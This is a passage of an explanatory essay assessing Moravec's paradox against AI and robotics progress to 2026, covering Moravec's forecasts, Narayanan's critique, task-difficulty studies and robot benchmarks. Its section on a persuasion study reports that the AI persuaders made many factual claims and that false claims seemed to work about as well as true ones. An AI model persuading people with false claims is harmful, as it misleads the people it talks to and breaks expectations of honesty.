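But an error of this size makes little difference to the date. Moravec thought computing power for a given price was doubling every year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes just over three years. He expected 100 million MIPS to reach home computers before 2030. This was a good forecast, because gaming graphics cards can now do roughly 100 trillion simple calculations a second, which is about the same amount.

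Moravec also attributed the slow progress of robots to a lack of computing power. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) argues that computers became much cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers' budgets for them fell just as fast. A typical AI program therefore ran at about 1 MIPS for thirty years, which he compared to an insect's brainpower. That was enough to prove simple theorems but far too little to analyse live video. When research computers reached about 100 MIPS in the 1990s, vehicles such as Navlab 5 could follow a road across a continent.

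### The map of human abilities

In the same 1998 article, Moravec imagined a landscape in which height stands for how hard an ability is for computers. He put arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks.

In Moravec's metaphor, computers are a flood covering this landscape. By 1998 the water had reached the foothills. It had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, when machines replaced human calculators and record clerks. Moravec expected it to cover the peaks by about 2048. It is too early to say whether he was right about when computers will match the last human abilities, but we can compare his predicted order with what has happened so far.

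Moravec was right that chess would come before locomotion and hand-eye coordination. Theorem proving is harder to place because it varies so much in difficulty. In 1956 a program by Newell, Simon and Shaw was finding proofs at about the level of a novice, and AI took another seventy years to prove major theorems. Simple proofs were relatively easy for machines, as Moravec thought, but proving major theorems turned out to be about as hard as anything machines have done.

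The map also has no labels for art, writing or scientific discovery. The physicist Max Tegmark redrew it for his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and Thompson (2023) reproduces the picture in *AI: The Great Flood*. Tegmark appears to put art and science on the highest ground, where Moravec had put movement and social interaction. He noted that the water had covered chess long ago, and he thought the critical height was AI design, because machines that could design better machines might raise the water level themselves.

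The change brings Moravec's picture closer to the popular forecast by putting creative work near the end. But a single peak labelled "art" is as misleading as a single foothill labelled "theorem proving", because DALL•E 2 could produce a competent illustration five years later, while AI may still be unable to develop an original style.

### A roadmap with reasoning last

Moravec's plan for building robots seems at first to contradict his paradox. He thought engineers should retrace the evolution of animals, beginning with robots that could do simple chores and adding abstract reasoning last. He planned four generations of "universal robots", which could run programs for many different jobs. The dates below come from Moravec (1991), and the computing power figures come from Moravec (2000).

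| Generation | Dates | Computing power | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000–2010 | 5,000 MIPS (a lizard) | Simple chores, following a fixed program |
| 2 | 2010–2020 | 100,000 MIPS (a mouse) | Learning from success and failure |
| 3 | 2020–2030 | 5 million MIPS (a monkey) | Rehearsing a task in simulation |
| 4 | 2030–2040 | 100 million MIPS (a human) | Abstract reasoning |

His example was a robot making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. If a first-generation robot keeps banging its elbow while chopping, the owner has to move the robot or ask the manufacturer for a fix. A second-generation robot bangs its elbow several times and gradually learns to use the other arm. A third-generation robot practises in a simulated kitchen first and gets it right when it cooks for real. A fourth-generation robot can also reason about cooking in general.

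Moravec expected robots to do simple chores before they could reason about the physical world. Computers could already reason in narrow fields, but only about symbols that people had prepared for them. He joked that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no idea what a bicycle or a disease was. A third-generation robot would have a working model of the things around it, and engineers could attach a reasoning program to that model so that its symbols referred to those things. Simple chores could come earlier because they didn't need human-level perception.

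His full forecast was therefore narrow reasoning first, then simple chores, then flexible physical skill, and general reasoning last. It matches the usual version of Moravec's paradox only in putting narrow reasoning first.

The second half of this order has not held up well. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) expected reasoning programs to lack "comprehensive verbal common sense" for decades, and thought that work on robot perception would contribute most to human-level intelligence. He was probably right about programs built from hand-written rules. But language models acquired a lot of common sense from text, without a body and before any robot could cook dinner in a stranger's kitchen.

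His timetable for robots was also too early. In 2000 he expected small robots that would vacuum a house by themselves, and those became common. He also thought that by about 2010 a person-sized robot might be able to do almost any simple chore, which has not happened.

Lack of computing power cannot be the whole reason. Expensive personal computers ran at about 1,000 MIPS in 2000. At Moravec's rate of doubling, they were less than three years from the 5,000 MIPS he thought a first-generation robot needed. Computers are now many thousands of times faster than that, but the robot he described is still not on sale. Either simple chores need far more computing than a lizard's brain provides, or the main obstacle was something else, such as software, training data or the robot's hands.

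Moravec described unreliability, an obstacle that faster computers don't remove. Factories that tried mobile robots rejected any that went wrong after a month of perfect work, for instance by getting stuck in a corner, running over an employee's foot or falling down the stairs. Customers would tolerate about one such failure every six months. The best experimental robots could find their way around an office for only a few days before getting confused.

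### Persuasion as a test of social interaction

Of the abilities at the peaks of Moravec's map, social interaction is the one where machines have come closest to matching humans. Simon had also expected it to remain human work, and guessed in 1960 that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen". In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion, an important part of social interaction, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

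In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, without being told whether it was a person or an AI, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders, who could win up to £1,000, included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

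| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost, and no individual in the first two experiments scored higher than the AI's average.

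The AI's main advantage was the amount it could write. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Conversations with more claims changed more minds, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

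The slowed-down AI still drew with some of the best debaters in the world, so the AI had more than speed, even though it may seem, like Deep Blue, to have won by speed alone.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

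The AI was better at changing minds than people were, but most of the effect wore off. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

These results count against putting all social interaction on the same peak as hand-eye coordination. A defender of Moravec could reply that typing arguments to a stranger is a recent skill, since writing is only a few thousand years old, while dealing with someone face to face is an ancient one. That distinction is fair, but it has to be made in advance, because the evolutionary argument can't predict anything if every ability a machine acquires is classed as recent only afterwards.

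Face-to-face persuasion would be a better test. Hackenburg and colleagues studied only text and only strangers, so a doctor or friend might be more persuasive than an AI to someone who already trusts them. Canvassers may also lose some of their skill when they have to type. But earlier research on political messages found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so seeing a face may add less than people expect.

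## The view that no general order exists

People usually defend Moravec's paradox with examples, such as a computer that beats a grandmaster but can't pick up the chess pieces. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has checked the pattern on a fair sample of tasks. He thinks the paradox reflects the values of AI technologists more than the facts, according to a 2026 notice, also titled *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he is a faculty associate.

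Narayanan mainly criticises the popular version of Moravec's paradox, which says that tasks people find hard are easy for machines, and tasks people find easy are hard for machines. Moravec made a narrower claim that only compared reasoning with perception and movement.

Allen Newell, who had helped Simon prepare the 1957 predictions, disputed even the narrower claim before Moravec published it in 1988. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, Newell (1983) called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals were hard. He traced the myth to a split between two groups of researchers. One group worked on recognising letters, speech and images. The other wrote programs that played games and proved theorems, and considered recognition intellectually trivial by comparison. Each group chose tasks that suited its own methods, so comparing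 their progress partly meant comparing those methods.

### Which tasks people count

Narayanan sorts tasks into four cells. The examples are his.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices |

He argues that AI researchers pay attention to only two of these cells. Football interests them because people show it can be done, and web search because it is so useful. Programmers solve thousands of tasks like measuring brightness without thinking them worth mentioning. Tasks that are hard for both people and computers, such as reading undeciphered ancient scripts, offer so little hope of progress that few serious researchers work on them.

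A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each cell. Machines find half of the tasks in each row easy, so knowing whether people find a task easy is no help in predicting whether machines will. A standard measure of correlation for a table like this runs from −1, when the two ratings are always opposite, to 1, when they always agree:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

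Here a is the number of tasks easy for both people and machines, b the number easy only for people, c the number easy only for machines, and d the number hard for both.

- **All 100 tasks:** (25 × 25 − 25 × 25) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0 / 2,500 = 0
- **Without the two matching cells:** (0 × 0 − 25 × 25) / √(25 × 25 × 25 × 25) = −625 / 625 = −1

Dropping half the tasks has changed the correlation from zero to −1. If researchers notice 5 of the 25 tasks in each matching cell, rather than none, the correlation is still −0.67.

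The even split is an assumption, so the example does not show that the true correlation is zero. But the second answer would be −1 for almost any split. If 40 tasks were easy for both, 40 were hard for both, and the other two cells held 10 each, the true correlation would be 0.6, but the contrasting tasks alone would still give −1. So even a long list of striking contrasts is not evidence about tasks in general.

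Memory can have the same effect on people who have never read any AI research. They tend to forget unsurprising cases, such as a computer adding two small numbers or failing to forecast a war, and remember surprising ones, such as a computer that can beat a grandmaster but can't pick up the chess pieces. They may therefore come to believe that human and machine abilities are opposites when they are merely different.

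The neglected cells also contain apparent exceptions to Moravec's narrower claim. Judging brightness is a kind of perception but is trivial for machines, and predicting share prices takes reasoning but is still hard for them. A defender could fairly reply that Moravec meant something more complex than measuring brightness when he wrote about perception.

### Computer vision

Narayanan's best historical example is computer vision, which people used to cite as proof of the paradox. Around 2012 and 2013, machines suddenly became much better at recognising objects because of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but they had not yet thought of running the networks on graphics chips.

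Someone who relied on Moravec's paradox in 2011 would have expected machine vision to stay poor for a long time. Narayanan thinks people who assume that robotics can't have a sudden breakthrough are making the same mistake, and he calls their assumption "false comfort."

This is a good argument against treating the paradox as a permanent limit. It is weaker against Moravec's own view, because he expected faster computers to improve machine vision, which is close to what happened.

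Object recognition is also only one part of vision. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) tested children and AI models on the same six kinds of cognitive task. The models did very well on vocabulary and very badly on mental rotation, which means imagining how a shape would look if it were turned.

Narayanan advises people to stop trying to predict breakthroughs and to prepare for technologies that already work, since new ones take so long to spread. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity, and Waymo was testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. The advice suits self-driving cars better than AI writing tools, which reached everyday use much faster.

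### Closed and open domains

Narayanan also disputes the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. Programs such as STRIPS, which could plan how to stack blocks, had impressed Moravec. Narayanan replies that such programs worked only in closed domains like chess, where fixed rules cover everything that can happen. They broke down on real problems, which need common sense. IBM's Watson, a later system, did brilliantly in narrow demonstrations but disappointed when people tried to use it elsewhere.

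He suggests two reasons why open domains might stay hard. One is a lack of feedback, because nobody can grade millions of legal arguments the way a chess program scores its own games. The other is a lack of knowledge, because reasoning alone can't give an AI doctor medical knowledge that nobody has discovered yet. In January 2026 he wrote that AI could not yet replace human experts in law or scientific research, and that he thought superhuman AI reasoning was a myth.

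Ten months later, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude and released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Yates, also a mathematician, thought AI had overtaken people in arguably the hardest kind of thinking they do.

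The proof is strong evidence against the claim that superhuman reasoning is a myth. It fits Narayanan's point about feedback much better, because a computer can check every line. But mathematics is not closed in the way chess is, because a mathematician may have to invent the concepts a proof needs, whereas a chess player chooses among a few dozen legal moves. If mathematics counts as a closed domain, then closed domains include some of the most creative work people do.

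Whether a domain is closed also depends on what counts as success. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight, and they think the AI proofs fail this standard. Lean can't check for insight, so by their standard proving a theorem is an open-ended task, and AI has yet to do it. AI has met the older standard of establishing that the theorem is true.

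The evidence from less tidy work is mixed. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI answers to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET. The workers thought 49.8% of the answers to legal tasks were usable without edits, the lowest share among 22 occupational groups. This is consistent with Narayanan's view of law, but the share for computing and mathematics was only 55.6%. Both figures are averages that include many older and smaller models.

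Office work that changes while someone is doing it also supports this view. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a set of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim while new emails keep arriving. The best AI agent tested in June 2026 completed 20.6% of them. Agents had particular trouble with information that nobody had stated outright or that changed halfway through. On the original OSWorld, whose tasks are mostly short and narrow, the leading agents scored about 80%.

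Persuasion is harder for him to explain. Changing a stranger's mind has no fixed rules, yet an AI did it better than champion debaters. Researchers can measure whether the stranger's opinion changed, though, so feedback may matter more than fixed rules.

### Paid work and partial tests

Narayanan's examples of tasks that are hard for everyone include building a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that would capture its energy. Nobody is paid to do this, and people who forecast automation care about paid work. A pattern within paid work could be useful to them even if it did not hold across all conceivable tasks.

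This restriction is legitimate because it doesn't depend on how well machines perform. The false correlation in the worked example came from choosing tasks because people and machines differed on them. Choosing tasks because employers pay for them is safer, but the list must be old enough to include work that machines have since taken over. A current list leaves out many of the tasks that were easiest for machines, such as most of the calculating that clerks once did by hand.

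Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, used the pattern to make such a forecast. Erdil agreed that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are at best weakly correlated, but denied that they are unrelated. On this account, machines should learn a task early if evolution has done little to refine the skill and training data is plentiful. A wide gap between ordinary people and the best, after equal training, is a rough sign that a skill is unrefined. People differ far more at mathematical research than at walking, for example.

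Erdil therefore predicted early automation of the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, digital art, and the parts of management that people can do remotely. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later. The forecast has held up well so far, especially for mathematics, but parts of it were fairly safe because AI was already good at programming by December 2024.

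*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) extended Erdil's reasoning to about 19,000 O\*NET tasks. Management and science were rated the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. These ratings don't test the paradox, because AI models assigned them using a description of the theory, and no machine attempted the tasks. One of the examples in the models' instructions was debugging software.

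Narayanan is right that the paradox has never been properly tested, but it could still be true. Several studies have compared how difficult a limited range of tasks is for humans and for machines. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models failed more often on programming tasks that took human experts longer. The logarithm of the time people needed explained about 80% of the variation in the models' success. Mertens and colleagues found a much weaker relationship in the same direction, with the AI's success rate falling by about 7 percentage points when a task took people ten times as long.

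Both results are the opposite of what the popular paradox predicts, since the tasks that took people longer were also harder for AI. But each study compared tasks of broadly one kind. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compared different kinds. It estimated how long a task could be, measured by the time a person needs to do it, for the best models to succeed in half of their attempts. For programming, mathematics and science questions, this was roughly one to three hours or more. For operating a computer by looking at the screen, it was 40 to 100 times shorter.

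In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave people and three AI models 100 puzzles of five types. They measured difficulty by how long people took and how much reasoning text the models produced. Within each type, the puzzles that were harder for people tended to be harder for the models, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, however, the correlations were negative, from −0.51 to −0.32, largely because people found the arithmetic puzzles hardest, while the models found them easiest and struggled most with mazes.

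A researcher could therefore get either answer by choosing which puzzles to use. This supports Narayanan's complaint about samples, but it is also consistent with a pattern like Moravec's, in which whole families of tasks are harder for machines than people expect.

The exceptions in other studies often involve perception. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 76% of the tasks that would take a skilled person over two hours were also hard for agents, but only 11% of those that would take under half an hour were easy for them. One obstacle was a pop-up window that moved around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but it had moved by the time the agent decided where to click. A different kind of exception appears in *CogToM* (2026), which tests understanding of other people's minds. On some types of question, human experts always agreed and AI models were right less than 30% of the time.

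### What a fair test would need

A fair test starts with a list of tasks fixed in advance. The simplest method would be to draw tasks at random, including manual tasks, from an old edition of a database such as O\*NET. Mertens and colleagues came closest, but they used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which a language model would save little time. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed most of the physical work the paradox is about. The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers also named its milestones in advance, though the organisers chose them by hand.

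The Riemann hypothesis shows why it helps to name a task in advance. In Zvi (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that sceptics could dismiss earlier results by asking whether AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had been naming it as a warning sign for decades. However, a single task can't establish a correlation.

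The test also needs a measure of human difficulty that doesn't depend on the machine results. Working time is convenient, but it makes copying out a phone book look harder than spotting the flaw in a proof. Years of training would rank surgery above cleaning, as most people do, but would give walking a difficulty of zero. A third option is Erdil's measure, the gap between ordinary and excellent performers. These measures would put the same tasks in different orders, so researchers should choose one before they see the results.

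Finally, the test needs a threshold that is the same for every task, such as reliable performance, and the date when a machine first passed it on each one. Tasks that no machine has passed must stay on the list, marked as unfinished. Dropping them would remove everything that is still hard for both people and machines, and repeat the error in the worked example.

If the tasks people find hardest had the earliest dates across the whole list, the popular version of the paradox would be right. If perception and movement came late but difficulty for people otherwise made no difference, the result would favour Moravec's narrower claim. Even then, Narayanan could argue that these tasks came late because researchers had neglected them, so the test would also have to record how much money and effort had gone into each task.

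## Physical work: factories, roads and homes

The forecast that physical labour would be automated first was right about factories. In 1961 General Motors installed the first industrial robot, Unimate, at a plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot metal parts out of a die-casting machine. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted a record 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than the year before. About 2 million robots work in Chinese factories, and China accounted for 54% of the world's new installations in 2024, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

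These counts cover programmable arms that can move along at least three axes. They exclude looms, bottling lines and other machines that automated repetitive manual work long before robots existed.

Reasoning programs were arguably demonstrated before factory robots, since Newell, Simon and Shaw's program was finding simple proofs in 1956. But nobody paid for those proofs, whereas Unimate did a job that General Motors would otherwise have paid people to do. Machines were in everyday use for structured physical work decades before they were for expert reasoning.

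### Rearranging the factory and the warehouse

Unimate could not see, but it could do its job by repeating the same motion because the die-casting machine left every part in the same place. Engineers have since built whole factories on this principle. Clamps hold each car door in the position the robot is programmed for, feeders turn every screw the same way up, and fences keep people out of the arm's reach.

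Most robots are still either programmed in advance or remotely operated to perform narrow, repetitive sequences, according to Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, a July announcement from Google DeepMind.

Warehouses took longer to rearrange. Workers used to walk the aisles to collect the items in each order. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose robots slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker who stays in one place. The robots move over a flat, marked floor that people normally stay off. The worker still picks out the item, because finding a toothbrush in a bin of mixed goods takes good vision and dexterity.

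Unloading a lorry is less orderly, since the boxes differ in size and may have shifted on the road. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes and handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). The robot has to identify the next box to take, but a box's stiff, flat sides make it far easier to grip than a shirt. Businesses are buying more machines for this sort of work. The IFR put worldwide shipments of professional service robots, which work outside manufacturing, at almost 250,000 in 2025, including about 117,000 for transport and logistics.

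### Driving, the middle case

Nobody can rearrange a public road as thoroughly as they can a factory. Lanes, signs and traffic laws provide some structure, but children and cyclists don't always follow them.

In the 2010s, company leaders expected self-driving cars to arrive quickly. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people could use them within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a fully autonomous car in a ride-hailing service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year.

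Brin's prediction was about three years too early, if the service Waymo opened in Phoenix in October 2020 counts as fulfilling it. Ford gave up in 2022, when it stopped funding the company developing its driving system. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, in a small number of cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat.

Waymo got further by taking on a smaller problem. It maps each city in detail before opening there, keeps its cars within a set area, and has remote staff who can guide a car when its software has low confidence in what to do. It has become a real transport business within those limits.

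In 2025, Waymo's researchers extended their comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers from 7.1 million to 56.7 million miles, and found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. The researchers were assessing their own employer, although they used crash reports that Waymo must file by law. The distance is still too short to compare deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one in 56.7 million miles.

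Driverless lorries have had a similar history. In October 2016 a lorry built by Otto, a company Uber had just bought, carried beer 120 miles down a Colorado motorway while its driver sat in the sleeping compartment. In December 2021 TuSimple sent a lorry 80 miles from Tucson towards Phoenix at night with nobody on board, but two years later it was closing its American business. Aurora began paid driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the lorry manufacturer's request.

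Driving a loaded truck on a motorway is hard to automate because the truck takes much longer to stop than a car. It has to detect a stalled vehicle from further away, and the crash is worse if it fails. Motorways are easier than city streets in other ways, since they have no pedestrians and few junctions.

### From a camera image to a movement

A towel has no equivalent of a road's lanes and signs, and it lies differently in a heap each time, so nobody can write down the right motion for every case. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric. A robot that grips too hard distorts the cloth, and one that grips too softly drops it.

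The usual modern approach is a vision-language-action model, which The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* describes as combining image recognition, language processing and control of movement. Designs vary, but the typical process is:

1. Cameras on the robot take pictures of the scene. The model divides each picture into small patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers.
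2. It converts an instruction, such as "put the cup on the table", into numbers of the same kind, and adds the current angle of each joint.
3. A large neural network, already trained on pictures and text from the internet, processes all of this together. That training is why the robot can recognise a cup it has never handled.
4. The network outputs a short series of movements, often covering about a second, which the motors carry out.
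5. The cameras take new pictures and the process repeats, so the robot can adjust if the cup slips.

In symbols, the model is a function f that gives the next k movements:

(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ) = f(images, instruction, joint angles)

To train a robot's neural network, people typically steer the robot through a task many times by remote control. The network then learns to predict what the operator did next, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. RT-2, an early version that Google DeepMind announced in 2023, represented each part of a movement as a whole number from 0 to 255, so that a language model could output movements as if they were text.

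To teach a robot to fold a shirt, people therefore have to supply demonstrations instead of rules. These demonstrations are much scarcer than text.

### What the best robots did in 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced on 10 November what Google DeepMind called its most capable vision-language-action model. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks and found it 20% to 30% faster than its predecessor. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some of the success rates.

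| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

These are big gains, and several tasks that were impossible can now be done, though unreliably. The weakest results are mostly for cloth and loose rubbish, which change shape when the robot touches them. Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, had similar trouble with plastic, tying a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and sealing a ziplock bag in 40%, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

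The new model did better in a factory. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reported that Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It took loose metal brackets out of a bin and placed them in the right containers with a 96% success rate. Older factory robots would have needed somebody to lay the brackets out first.

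It is hard to know how reliable the 96% figure is. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) pointed out that Google DeepMind had not disclosed the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true success rate could easily be as low as 80%. And if 96% is the rate for each bracket, the robot fails on about one bracket in 25, which would soon hold up a car factory. Humanoids also have to compete with ordinary automation on cycle time, energy use and maintenance costs, as IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* notes.

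The best evidence from homes came in December. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reported that the American startup Sunday had put its robot, Memo, in 20 homes where it had not been trained. Over several weeks, Memo handled 1,860 garments in 121 rounds of folding, or about 15 a round. It worked without remote control 99.8% of the time, and no hardware broke. Owners could choose how it sorted more than 20 types of clothing into four piles.

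Sunday reported all these figures, and the 99.8% measures how little help Memo needed, not how well or how quickly it folded. In an earlier evaluation, the same model had a folding success rate of 99.1%. If that rate applies to each garment, about one round in eight would include a failure, which would be a nuisance but harmless.

This is partly why so many companies started with laundry. In 凤凰网's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), the roboticist Ayanna Howard says that dropping a garment rarely damages it. Folding also lets the robot stay in one place while people bring it the clothes. The engineer Matei Ciocarlie calls the home the ultimate unstructured environment, but these robots avoid most of it, much as Amazon's robots avoid the grasping. Folding in one spot therefore doesn't show that a robot can collect socks from under a bed.

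Price is another obstacle. An earlier folding machine, Laundroid, cost $16,000, and its maker went bankrupt in 2019. Weave Robotics charges $8,000 for its Isaac robot, or $449 a month, which is a lot for folding alone. Some other home robots still need human operators. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a robot called Neo that attempts laundry and other chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it from elsewhere.

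### Language models as robot drivers

General-purpose language models have recently become surprisingly good at controlling robots by writing and running code. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By its fifth attempt, the model had produced a painting that Williams considered astonishingly good.

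Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is a more systematic test. It gave several language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new rooms.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But across 90 attempts, the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and got no laundry into the washing machine.

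The models succeeded mostly at tasks with rigid objects in known positions, or where the hard part was working out what to do. Moravec would have expected roughly this pattern. Because the robot was simulated, the test shows little about how well the same models would perform with real friction, worn motors or wet plates.

Results on real robots are worse but improving fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one rating, in which the odds that one system outscores another depend on the difference between their ratings:

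odds = 10^(difference ÷ 400)

π0, the best system of October 2024, had a rating of about 1,250, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2,051. With a lead of about 800 points, GPT-6.2 Astra would outscore π0 at odds of about 100 to 1. The leader's odds against π0 doubled about every five months for two years, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks.

However, beating an old rival 100 times out of 101 is far from doing a job. On the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark, the top language model finished one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115. Playground calculated that if the recent pace held for a year, the model would finish nine in ten, and each success would take three minutes and cost $12. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter.

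Playground has also followed five benchmarks since January 2025, counting the tasks on which the best system succeeds in at least four attempts out of five. Over one year that share grew only from 17% to 25%, but in the next three months it reached 43%. Three months is a short time from which to project a year, and Playground's business is evaluating robot models, so it has some interest in the field looking exciting. Still, Narayanan's warning against assuming that robotics can't have a sudden breakthrough looks more plausible than it did in January.

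People in the industry are more cautious about homes. In AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), the head of a Chinese company expects humanoids to do most general tasks on spoken instructions as early as 2027, but thinks they will take much longer to become useful around the house.

### Four physical milestones

In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to date several physical achievements. Four of them can now be checked.

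| Milestone | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A two-legged robot beats the best human runners over 5 km in a city | Met in effect, April 2026 |
| A machine drives a truck | Met on some motorway routes: December 2021 with nobody on board, 2025 for paid deliveries |
| A robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop worker | Not met, but close for towels |
| A robot assembles any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions | Apparently not met |

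Robots improved fastest at running. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes, fell once and needed several battery changes. A year later, a robot that steered itself, made by the phone company Honor, won the same event in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of about 57 minutes.

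At its average pace in that race, the Honor robot would have covered 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than the men's road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds. The race was not a 5 km one, and the robots ran on a separate track from the people. But the milestone only required running fast through streets, so April 2026 is a fair date for it. The race did not test whether robots can cross the rough ground that Simon wrote about.

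Whether the truck milestone has been met depends on how much of the job it includes. Machines have driven trucks along motorways without help, but a truck driver also secures the load, deals with burst tyres, and backs into unmapped yards.

For laundry, the closest result comes from the French startup Gobano Robotics, whose robot spent 18 hours folding white towels in an industrial laundry. DeGeurin reports that it succeeded 99.5% of the time, by the company's own account, but folded only 68% as many towels as a human worker would have. So it fails the test on speed, and towels are about the easiest laundry to fold. An employer may still find such a robot worth buying before it reaches the milestone, because in 18 hours it folds as much as a person does in about 12, which is longer than most people's shift.

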